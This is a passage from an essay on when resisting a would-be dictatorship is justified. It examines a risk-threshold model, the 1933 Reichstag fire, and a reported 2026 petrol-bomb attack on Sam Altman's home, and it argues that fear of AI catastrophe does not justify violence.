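The model counts harm to innocent people only as part of C. If kidnapping officials' children made a revolt more likely to succeed, that would count in favour of doing it under the formula. The ban on deliberately attacking innocent bystanders rules it out regardless of the result. The model also leaves out who would suffer the harm counted in C. A group might readily accept a C of 10 if most of the people killed would be outside the group. The calculation can therefore show that an act would be pointless or premature, but a favourable result does not show that the act is permissible, and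 the requirements of necessity and proportionality still apply.

Early resistance can also help the ruler. On 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, the Dutch communist Marinus van der Lubbe set fire to the German parliament, hoping to rouse workers against the Nazis. Most historians think he acted alone. The next day Hitler's government obtained an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties, and police used it to arrest thousands of communists. Van der Lubbe was right about the threat and how little time was left to stop it, but his action made the dictatorship easier to build.

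The model can also include the danger of provoking a crackdown. If resisting a harmless government had a one in ten chance of turning it into a permanent dictatorship, the threshold for costly resistance when the opportunity to resist is disappearing fast would rise from 22% to 36%. If resistance also strengthened a real would-be dictator, as the fire did, s1 would fall and the threshold would rise further.

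The most serious problem is that all the numbers are invented. Nobody can reliably measure the loss from a permanent dictatorship, and people who are frightened enough can choose a number that justifies almost anything. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 22% to about 0.3%. Someone who thought all future generations were at stake could lower it further, and would then feel entitled to act on a rumour. A president could use the same arithmetic to jail the opposition on a slight suspicion that it was planning a coup.

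Capping L would be arbitrary, since a permanent dictatorship might be an enormous loss. A better protection is to require evidence that other people can check before anyone uses force, however much seems to be at stake.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

An attack in 2026 shows how this reasoning can go wrong. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to an outside gate but injuring nobody. According to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. They say he was carrying a document that warned of "our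 impending extinction" and encouraged others to kill.

He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that, according to his lawyer, he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. If a court accepts this, it may hold him less responsible, but that would not justify the attack.

Reports of a second attack on Sam Altman's house two days later appear to be mistaken. Conor McGlynn, a Harvard doctoral student, described both incidents as apparent assassination attempts in an essay for Compact. But police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, after a possible gunshot nearby. OpenAI said the incident had no connection to Altman, according to Fox News' *Two arrested in possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026).

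Prosecutors describe the motive as fear that AI would kill everyone, not fear of an AI dictatorship. But either fear can support the argument that the loss would be total and time is running out, so somebody must act now. Even if the danger is real, that argument does not justify trying to kill the head of an AI company.

Unlike a dictator, Altman ran a company that was subject to courts, regulators and legislatures, and opponents of AI could vote, sue, strike and campaign against it. California had required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans since January. Critics may reasonably think such laws are far too weak, but people who can campaign for stronger ones still have gentler means available.

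The attack also had almost no chance of achieving its supposed aim. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and appointed two interim replacements in three days, and the company survived until he returned. If he had died in April 2026, OpenAI would have found a successor and its competitors would have carried on. In the model, killing him would have been no more likely to prevent the catastrophe than acting later (s1 would be no higher than s2), so no value of p would favour acting now.

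Killing Altman would have been closer to punishment without a trial than to defending others, because it would not have stopped the development of AI. A defender of the attack might say that he was liable to harm because he was knowingly putting everybody's life at risk, like a drunk driver speeding towards a crowd. But injuring the driver may be permissible because it stops the car. The claim that Altman is imposing such a risk is also a prediction that experts dispute, whereas bystanders can see the speeding car. The fire also endangered people who had no part in his decisions, including his husband, their toddler and the guard.

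McGlynn draws on two writers of the 1960s to ask why such violence might appeal to people. Frantz Fanon, who supported Algeria's war of independence, thought that violence could restore a sense of agency to people whom colonial rule had made powerless. The philosopher Hannah Arendt replied that power comes from people acting together, and that violence usually leads only to more violence. Even if Fanon was right about how violence feels, the attacker's sense of agency could not justify burning someone else's home. In an exception that now looks prescient, Arendt thought that robot soldiers could let one man rule by violence without anyone's support. That is a reason for people to use their collective power before such machines exist, and petrol bombs do nothing to build that power.

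The attack harmed its supposed cause instead. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, had to explain that the suspect had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages on its online forum. None explicitly called for violence. The city's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the country should reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

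Jenkins has a point about language that presents individuals as monsters or hints that they deserve to die. But warning that AI could become impossible to control is different from calling for someone to be killed, and the warning may be true. If campaigners stopped giving such warnings because an unstable listener might react badly, voters and legislators would lose their best reason to act while lawful action is still easy. Campaigners can reduce the danger by saying what they want people to do, such as support a particular bill, and by condemning violence before anyone commits it.
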